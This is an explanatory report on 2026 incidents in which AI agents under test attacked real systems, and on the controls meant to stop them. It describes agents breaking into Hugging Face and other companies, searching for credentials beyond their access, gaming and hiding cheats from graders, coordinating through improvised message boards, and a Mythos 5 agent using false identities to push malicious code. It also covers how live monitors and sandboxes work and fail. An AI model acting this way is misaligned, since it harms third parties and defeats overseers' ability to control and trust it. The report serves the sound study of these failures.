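# Are current safeguards adequate for future AI agents that cheat, deceive people or probe networks?

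## What are these controls, and what would it mean for them to hold?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser, a code terminal or an email account to work through many steps with little human direction. Businesses use agents to write software, check web pages and manage cloud accounts. Agents sometimes take actions that nobody wanted, so AI companies, governments and the owners of ordinary computer systems use a mixture of controls to prevent such actions or contain their effects. Some of these controls are new and part of the model, while others, such as passwords and code review before release, are much older than AI agents. There was little evidence of how well these controls work together until 2026, when agents under test entered or targeted real outside systems and the organisations involved published what they found.

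### A failed upload

An agent at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the command and asked the user how to proceed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the case and announces that this check will become the standard setting in the company's programming tool.

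The agent had a job to finish and couldn't do it the proper way, but another way was available. The companies' records describe similar episodes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and began searching through files for other credentials it might use. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dates a more troubling episode to May 2026. During training, it unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive without internet access. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to break through an internal software server to reach the documents, but failed.

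Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as finding the answers instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a boat-racing game in which an AI player learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. Misaligned behaviour is a broader term for any action that departs from what the model's developers or users intended, whatever the cause. The attempt to publish the report was misaligned in this sense, although the agent had no obvious score to game.

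Not everyone in the field uses the word so broadly. The engineers behind Anthropic's automatic check reserve it for a model that pursues a goal of its own, which they say they do not currently see in practice. Outside experts disagreed in the same way about the word "rogue" when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward rejected the word because the agent was cheating at a task OpenAI had given it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. The broad sense is the useful one for judging controls, because a leaked report is just as public whatever led the agent to leak it.

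### Five groups of controls

The developer is responsible for training and built-in safeguards. Training shapes what an agent tries to do. A better-trained agent would have told the user that the upload had failed and waited. Built-in safeguards are filters that the developer runs alongside the model. The most important one here is the cyber classifier, which detects and blocks hacking-related requests or actions. It probably wouldn't have caught anything in the failed upload case, because publishing a file is not hacking.

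Either the developer or the business that deploys an agent can monitor it. A live monitor checks the agent's actions as they happen and can block them or stop the run, while an offline monitor reviews records afterwards. The check that blocked publication of the report is a live monitor. It allows routine steps, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, without review. A second AI model reviews anything riskier. It first makes a fast yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision passes to a person.

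That second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes them so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. Other monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This reasoning can expose a bad plan behind an innocent-looking command, but models do not always write down everything that drives their actions.

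Cyber defences are the responsibility of whoever owns the system the agent touches, which may be the developer, an employer, a bank or a stranger. One such defence is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. A sandbox can fail because an agent breaks out or because someone has left a way out open, and the 2026 incidents include both. Another defence is least privilege, which means giving a user, program or agent only the access its task requires. Anthropic describes a violation of this principle in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control of the whole cloud account. In the upload case, a rule blocking traffic to public sites would have kept the report inside the company even if every other control had failed.

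Human judgement is a control wherever a person must approve something, such as when a user sees a permission request, a programmer reviews a proposed change, or a bank clerk takes a call. Social engineering attacks this control directly by deceiving people into granting access or approval. Phishing is social engineering that uses fraudulent messages.

The protection a person adds depends heavily on what they are asked to review. Users of Anthropic's tool approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people have less to lose in a study's practice environment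 than when working on their own code, so the gap between people and the automatic check may be smaller in real offices. Even so, approval is weak evidence that anyone has thought about the action.

A reporting channel is any route by which an agent, an employee, a victim or a company can report a problem to someone who can act on it. These channels have no single operator. The question sent back to the user after the failed upload was a very simple report. If the file had gone public, a stranger who noticed it would have needed someone at Anthropic to report it to.

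Agents need such a route as well. Anthropic (2026) found that an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a fault in the test software. The model tried to give up seven more times and ended up breaking into a third party's systems. Other channels run from a company to the outside world. After the Hugging Face break-in, Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises and published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

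### Four meanings of "hold"

When a company says that its safeguards held, it may mean that the harmful act never took place, that someone detected it in time to stop it, that it went through but did little damage, or that an investigator discovered it later and somebody repaired the harm. The upload case could end in any of these ways. The check could refuse the command. A monitor could cut the connection halfway through the transfer. The report could go online but contain nothing confidential, because the agent had no access to confidential material. Or a review the following week could find the file, and the company would then take it down and replace any passwords in it.

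A control can pass one of these tests and fail another. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test in which a Claude model uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The registry's security systems did not prevent the upload, but they removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, though it could have done more damage if it had stayed up longer.

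It is hard to judge whether misbehaviour was detected in time, because the answer depends on whether the delay is measured from the start of the behaviour or from the first alert. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, found in July 2026 that agents in one of its exercises had been targeting real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff shut down every run within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had started three days before that alert.

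Detection also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents scanning the company's research network. Staff investigated and traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The tool worked, but people made the wrong decision about what the alert meant.

In the weakest sense, controls hold if people discover the harm and repair it afterwards, and sometimes that is all the controls achieve. Anthropic found its first three incidents in July by going back through 141,006 test runs, the earliest of them from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The value of such late discovery depends on whether the harm can be undone. Anthropic grades agent errors from zero (such as overwriting a scratch file) to ten (such as leaking a company's entire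 source code). Late discovery is good enough for errors near the bottom of that scale, but only prevention or a very fast stop is of much use near the top.

Prevention is measured as a rate. When Anthropic's engineers first tested their live monitor on a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17% of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The engineers call this a large improvement for people who had been running agents with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reading every request carefully. Whether such a control holds therefore depends partly on what it replaces and on how many times a day agents try something it should block.

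### Overreach and misuse

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and do more than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming that a shared resource is private. An attacker may have hijacked it through instructions planted in a web page or file, which is known as prompt injection. Or it may have a goal of its own. A fifth, simpler reason is that the user is a criminal and the agent follows instructions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers such criminal operations, including hacking, surveillance and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

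This section is about agents that exceed their task without anyone prompting them to. Deliberate misuse by people is relevant where the same defence has to stop both. A bank's login page faces the same attempted entry whether a criminal ordered it or an agent tried it while looking for an answer, and a weak password fails in both cases.

Other controls work against either misuse or overreach, but not both. Asking the user for permission helps when the user is honest, but not when the user is the attacker. Closing an account stops a criminal customer, but an agent running in its developer's own laboratory has no customer account to close. Anthropic built its cyber classifiers to stop people from using Claude against others, and its live monitor to stop Claude from doing what its user would not want. Success against misuse is therefore poor evidence of success against overreach, and vice versa.

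### Why hacking tests run with safeguards off

Much of the 2026 evidence comes from tests of hacking ability, usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a practice target. Testers usually switch off the cyber classifiers for these exercises. They want to learn the most a model could do, so that the developer can decide what protection it needs before release, and they learn little about that if a filter keeps interrupting the model. The classifiers can also trigger on the exercise's instructions, because these describe an attack. When Anthropic later ran its classifiers over the records of three incidents, they triggered almost at once, on the instructions alone.

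AISI went further and gave its agents open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. Anthropic says testing without safeguards is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. In the incidents it reported, containment had failed without anyone knowing.

Other controls were active while the classifiers were off. Anthropic's models kept their safety training. AISI's agents ran under general security monitoring in a sandbox that separated them from its other systems. The affected registries, code platforms and companies had their usual defences. The incidents are direct evidence about all these controls. They are not evidence that cyber classifiers fail, and the developers' statements that their public safeguards would have caught the behaviour are based on reconstruction after the event.

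The rate of bad behaviour in these tests is not the rate to expect in ordinary use either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that hacking exercises reward persistence and working around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Some of the tasks may have no solution. Before the Hugging Face break-in, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test concerned had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

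However, the results are relevant beyond the artificial setting of the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. The company found such behaviour in its staff's own use of the model as well as in tests, though with minimal real-world impact. Safeguards are also reduced outside tests. Anthropic gives some early-access partners models with weaker cyber safeguards for defensive security work, and its model Claude Mythos 5 runs without those safeguards. These partners therefore use the models under conditions close to those of the tests.

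## Why do researchers expect agents to cheat, conspire and probe systems?

Researchers expect agents to cheat, conspire and probe systems because of how developers train them. Once a model has learned to predict text, its developer puts it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a huge number of tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader might be a set of software tests, a stored answer or another AI model. In each case it measures a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a capable agent can sometimes score well without doing what the developer wants.

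Researchers draw from this an argument that ends with agents crossing boundaries although nobody meant to teach them to:

1. Training rewards success as the grader measures it.
2. Some training tasks have flaws, and some are impossible to do in the intended way.
3. On those tasks, an unintended route sometimes earns the reward.
4. Training reinforces the use of such routes, and the habit carries over to other tasks.
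5. An agent with more persistence and skill finds more of these routes, including some that run through systems it has no business touching.

None of the five steps requires malice or a secret plan. Some researchers also forecast an AI takeover, but one can accept all five steps and reject that forecast. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" to describe motives that centre on performing well in training and evaluations. Its author thinks current models already show something like this, since they routinely write the expected answers to tests into their code, train on test data and play down problems in their work. The author also finds the behaviour somewhat incoherent so far, and acknowledges that the analysis of where it leads is speculative.

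### Flawed tasks, and what they pay

Few people dispute that flawed tasks get into training. OpenAI tries to repair them but concedes that unstable infrastructure, small misconfigurations and the scale of its training runs make it hard to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. Its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes two cases in which an agent found an unintended solution and was rewarded for it.

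In one case, the agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, and it copied the answer exactly. In the other case, the agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had far more control over the machine than the job needed, and used that control to change the time.

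The case of the agent with the library is more damning than that of the agent with the post, because the first agent had an honest way to do its task and avoided it. The second had an instruction that no permitted action could satisfy, and it did literally what the instruction asked. Managers might disagree about whether an employee who did the same deserved thanks or a reprimand. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to draw the line in training, because people often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was fairly mundane, such as looking up answers on public websites or in the saved history of a piece of code.

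OpenAI has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but the ones it hasn't observed may be getting harder to find. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that reward hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have improved. They also warn that if a developer penalises only the cheats that a monitor detects, training can favour the cheats that the monitor misses.

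### How a shortcut becomes a habit

One rewarded shortcut among millions of attempts might seem too little to matter. Whether it does depends on the arithmetic of reinforcement, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets out for a common training method. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt has an "advantage", which is how far its score lies above or below the group's average. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and those attempts have a mean advantage Ā. With each batch of training, the behaviour's weight in the model, measured on a logarithmic scale, changes by

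Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Beam's developers took the idea from population genetics, in which a trait spreads according to how common it already is and how much it helps those that carry it. They found that these two quantities together predicted how behaviours changed during reinforcement learning better than the starting frequency alone.

Under this formula, a cheat that the model never tries gets no reinforcement, however high it would have scored. A rare cheat spreads slowly at first, then faster as it becomes common. A cheat that scores no better than honest work doesn't spread, which is why impossible tasks are so dangerous in training. Every honest attempt fails, so the group's average is close to zero and a single successful cheat scores far above it. An agent that correctly reports that the task can't be done gets the same zero as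 one that submits nonsense, unless the developer rewards the report. The formula also reinforces honesty when honest work scores better.

A more ambitious account, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), appeared in December. In it, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and test it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Asking what the grader will probably check helps on nearly every task, unlike knowing how to exploit one broken test.

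An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, points to the same conclusion. In it, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very improbable and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough. A toy model can show only that this is possible, but the prediction is uncomfortable because developers usually vary the tasks to make good behaviour general.

OpenAI's training records are messier evidence, but they concern models that later broke into real systems. The company reviewed the models' chains of thought and found that cheating had risen over the training runs behind the incident. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed infrastructure that was out of bounds, especially when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. The argument predicts both increases, but OpenAI was looking for behaviour it already knew had occurred, and its figures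 on probing come from part of a single run. It also had no comparison run without the flawed tasks, so the records don't show how much of the cheating and probing those tasks caused.

### Tricks, or a general aim of pleasing the grader?

If an agent has learned many separate tricks, its developer can fix the tasks and train the tricks away. The problem is harder if the agent has learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Such an agent behaves perfectly whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended, so good behaviour doesn't distinguish it from an agent that does what its developer wants.

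Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way round this. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one way of writing code and users who prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. Call the grader G, the other authority D and the behaviour f, and let R stand for the share of attempts that show f. The measure is

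R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader over the other authority, and a negative result means the reverse. For most comparisons the researchers used a version on a logarithmic scale, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change. To check the method, they trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

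They then applied it to OpenAI's model o3, using versions saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the grader's influence on the model also rose during training, while the model's preferences among the other authorities changed much less.

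The 9% matters as much as the 87%. In the 9% condition, the late version would have looked more honest than the early one, but it was apparently honest because it predicted that honesty would benefit it.

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face models found that the agents sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader, and discussed this openly in their chains of thought. The attempts that OpenAI observed didn't alter the records that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, and it found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

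The o3 result may not hold generally. The versions tested lacked the safety training that released models have had. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others, and all the tasks involved programming. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model, and Olmo 3 may have had much less reinforcement learning than o3. Still, it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seekers.

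Training a model to cheat seems to make it favour what its grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had trained to reward hack. Its average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model. Anthropic ran a simulation inspired by parts of the attack on Hugging Face. A model that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs, while eight other models never attacked. A strong habit of cheating can apparently extend to breaking into someone else's systems. But whatever habits the other eight models had picked up in training were not enough to produce an attack in this simulation, which is a serious objection to the view that the whole sequence is inevitable.

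### Persistence and the unsolvable tasks

The best evidence on impossible tasks comes from the hacking test behind the Hugging Face incident. Agents that were supposed to work separately turned an internal software server into a message board, where they left requests and results for one another. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there. An unsolved task was more than forty times as likely as a solved one to come up.

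The test's creators suspected that a fraction of the tasks were impossible, but repeated failure doesn't prove it, and some of the unsolved tasks may just have been very hard. Whether a task was impossible or just very hard probably made little difference to how the agents behaved. They rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that they often turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked. Agents that could do more reasoning were more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products allow.

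Hard tasks also take longer, so these figures don't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time. An agent might have explored because it was stuck, or it might have come across the message board only because it ran for longer. Either would be a problem for developers who want agents to work alone for days, since long jobs give agents plenty of time to come across such things and many chances to get stuck.

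Skill matters as well as time. The agent that tried to break through OpenAI's software server in May failed, but less than three weeks later other agents got through, partly by using information that agents had left for one another. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the Hugging Face break-in, than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Greater skill can lead to more cheating even if it doesn't make an agent more willing to cheat, because more of the agent's attempts succeed and training reinforces only the successes.

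### Do agents conspire?

Most of the evidence that agents conspire involves something less deliberate than an agreement to do wrong. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange messages through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents learned to communicate through improvised channels when that tool was switched off. Typically, an agent wrote a note in shared storage, as a memory aid or to see how the system worked. Another agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present and started using the same place to ask for help. Training then reinforced the practice. OpenAI believes it grew out of training in legitimate teamwork, which rewards agents for helping each other.

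In one training run the company measured, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that the other agents weren't meant to have, rose sharply. A plausible explanation is that sharing answers earned the agents reward, while idle notes didn't.

Agents can also spread cheating without helping one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each of which had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When they could read a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat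 then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In gpt-4.1, an older OpenAI model, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or the cheat may simply show a stuck agent some code that works. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label matters. Merely telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, without any example to copy. But agents copied rejected cheats too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Rejecting a cheat but leaving it where other agents can see it is therefore a poor way to stop them from copying it.

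It is less clear how far the habit spreads. Within a single conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that always cheated. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. On the networks' second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

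Honest agents could also reduce cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest teammate, only 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was recorded as accepted.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that a different study found an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem contained the kind of fault that invites cheating. The results therefore support the claim that agents that share their work can copy cheats, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

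### The case for a narrower reading

Critics of the argument start from that last point. They argue that broken tests provoke cheating, so it would be a mistake to infer a settled habit from how agents behave in them. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents together. Its preliminary experiments give this some support. When the models ran with the software and instructions of a public product, their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

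Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its own four incidents is the fullest statement of the narrower view from a developer. Its models never departed from the exercises they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no coordination and no goal beyond the task. It also searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other internal activity and found no other case as severe.

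Anthropic also looked for the cause in training. It was most concerned about biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that they were attacking real systems. It found examples in training, but they didn't become more common as training went on, so the company concluded that its training tasks probably don't reward the behaviour directly. This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that reinforcement learning strengthens every bad habit. It is weaker evidence about cheating, because biased reasoning is a different habit and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

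The fact that the agents pursued only their assigned tasks counts against the idea that they had ambitions of their own. But it does little to weaken the argument from reward, which predicts that agents will pursue their assigned tasks too hard. Blaming flawed tests also has limits, because ordinary work is full of broken logins, missing files and contradictory instructions. The agent that tried to publish a report after a failed upload, for example, wasn't taking a hacking test.

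The critics have a stronger case about rates measured in simulations, which may make an agent look either worse or better than it would be at work. In Anthropic's re-creation of its most serious incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the results to the real world. By contrast, Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised a test of reward-seeking and sided with the user because they expected the graders to reward that.

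### Evidence that would decide between them

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one on the usual mixture of tasks and the other on that mixture after people had removed every flawed task they could find. If broken tests merely provoke cheating, the two copies should cheat about equally when given a broken test. If training builds a habit, the copy trained on the usual mixture should cheat more, sometimes even on sound tasks that it could have solved honestly. The agent that copied the software library is some evidence for habit, but it is a single case.

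Researchers can also change what an agent knows halfway through a task and see whether it changes course. Anthropic reran its incidents from chosen points with edited evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when added clues showed that nobody had authorised it, so its fault was largely a careless assumption about what the exercise allowed. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on as the signs of a real target grew stronger, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A confusing test environment explains Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly well but Mythos 5's rather poorly.

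Neither experiment would show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Anthropic's search of 481 million records is the largest count so far, but Anthropic was looking for severe cases, and the records it describes come mainly from testing and training. A count of smaller oversteps in everyday work, repeated for each new model on jobs of the same length, would be more informative. If the habit is real and training strengthens it, the rate should rise as developers add reinforcement learning, unless their safety training keeps pace. If flawed tests are the main cause, the rate should stay low, and the oversteps should cluster around tasks that were broken to begin with.

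## What did agents do to real systems in 2026, and what stopped them?

Only a handful of severe cases came to light in 2026, and all of them happened during tests. They differ in how the agents reached real systems, what ended the activity and how long it took anyone to notice.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The largest case began with a routine test of two models' hacking ability at OpenAI. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not plan to release. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach the internal software server that agents had already attacked in May.

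OpenAI had several chances to see that this arrangement was failing. In late May, around the time agents first got through the server to the internet, an internal team saw some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 26 June, agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the server. The on-call team decided not to stop the test, and the agents kept control for more than a week, until their traffic overloaded the server and took it down on 4 July. Staff who investigated the outage found the intrusion, took the server offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July with a fresh copy of the server, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood that agents were talking to one another.

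Agents reached the public internet again the next day. On 10 July one of them found exposed login details belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them where other agents could read them. Over the next three days agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, read private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from their first command on one server to administrator-level control in several parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. One agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's own code, but the change never went into use.

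OpenAI planned neither of the two events that ended the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them, because the agents had not been discussing any approaching limit. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data.

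OpenAI finally found its own agents through an alert about a different intrusion. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual account activity inside the company's research network, where agents were still running and had taken control of more systems. Some of these agents came from another internal model and had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials.

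OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked all runs of the hacking test. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. The company reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents harmed Hugging Face and, to a lesser extent, people whose exposed accounts and applications they had used as storage or as a base.

### What the outside investigators found

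OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood team about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their chains of thought, and a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the message board. The three investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. To check how complete the material was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

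Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part. The research model accounted for about 95% of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. But they had read the research paper that describes the test, and concluded from it that the grader would check how each agent had obtained its answer. So they spent most of their later effort making their cheating look legitimate. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because files there might reveal how the grader worked.

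Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get past a grader that they thought would read their records. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so any of the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the answer it already had.

The agents also organised themselves as a group. The agent that started the board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents looked for those with little working time left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group information. Agents sometimes came into conflict, and they developed rules about who could stop or veto a piece of work.

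The argument from reward doesn't fully explain this behaviour, because an agent that sacrifices its own task for the group is not maximising its own score. The chains of thought show that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI's training in teamwork may explain that inclination, but finding out was outside the investigators' remit.

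The investigation was limited in other ways too. The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI set the period they examined as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the intrusions into OpenAI's own network after 13 July. Nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. The investigators could not run the research model, so they could not replay the incident with altered evidence. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication and did remove some context about the model's training. The investigators state that it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, and they took no payment.

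Another limit is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did much of the reading. Many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read, so the team used about $400,000 worth of computing credit from OpenAI to have Sol agents search and summarise them. The team did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so the account of why agents acted as they did may be too favourable to them. The counts of messages are fairly reliable because they rest largely on matching text patterns.

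### The four Claude incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and had found three cases by the next day. A fourth turned up in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises that one outside partner had built. In each one, Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not define which systems belonged to the exercise. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

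In one exercise, the partner had given a fictional company a name that matched a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its practice target, found the real company online and attacked it instead in four runs. It took login details and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's September assessment adds that the model deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never made it stop.

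Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the harmful package to the Python registry. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it encountered gave the year as 2026. It needed an account to publish the package, and it even tried to find money for a phone number to register one. One of the 15 systems that ran the package belonged to a security company that routinely scans new software. Claude obtained credentials from that system and used them to enter the company's database. Anthropic notes that Claude had not known the company existed when it published the package.

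An internal research model, also unable to reach its practice target, scanned about 9,000 real systems and broke into one company's application. It first concluded that it was working inside a copy of the entire internet, but later realised that the application had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped. In July Anthropic found this encouraging because its newest model had behaved best. The September assessment was less positive, because when researchers reran the model from points in the record of the incident, it continued the attack most of the time. Its decision to stop may therefore have been luck.

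The fourth incident, the oldest, dates from January and involves the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that could not abort its exercise. Anthropic's July search missed a batch of records from tests with internet access, and staff found them only while assembling material for METR, which is investigating all four incidents. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others but does not consider it more severe.

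### AISI's tests of 25 to 28 July

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old practice network with a new one. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, but maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. The maintainer saw that the code was malicious and refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming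 back under a new name.

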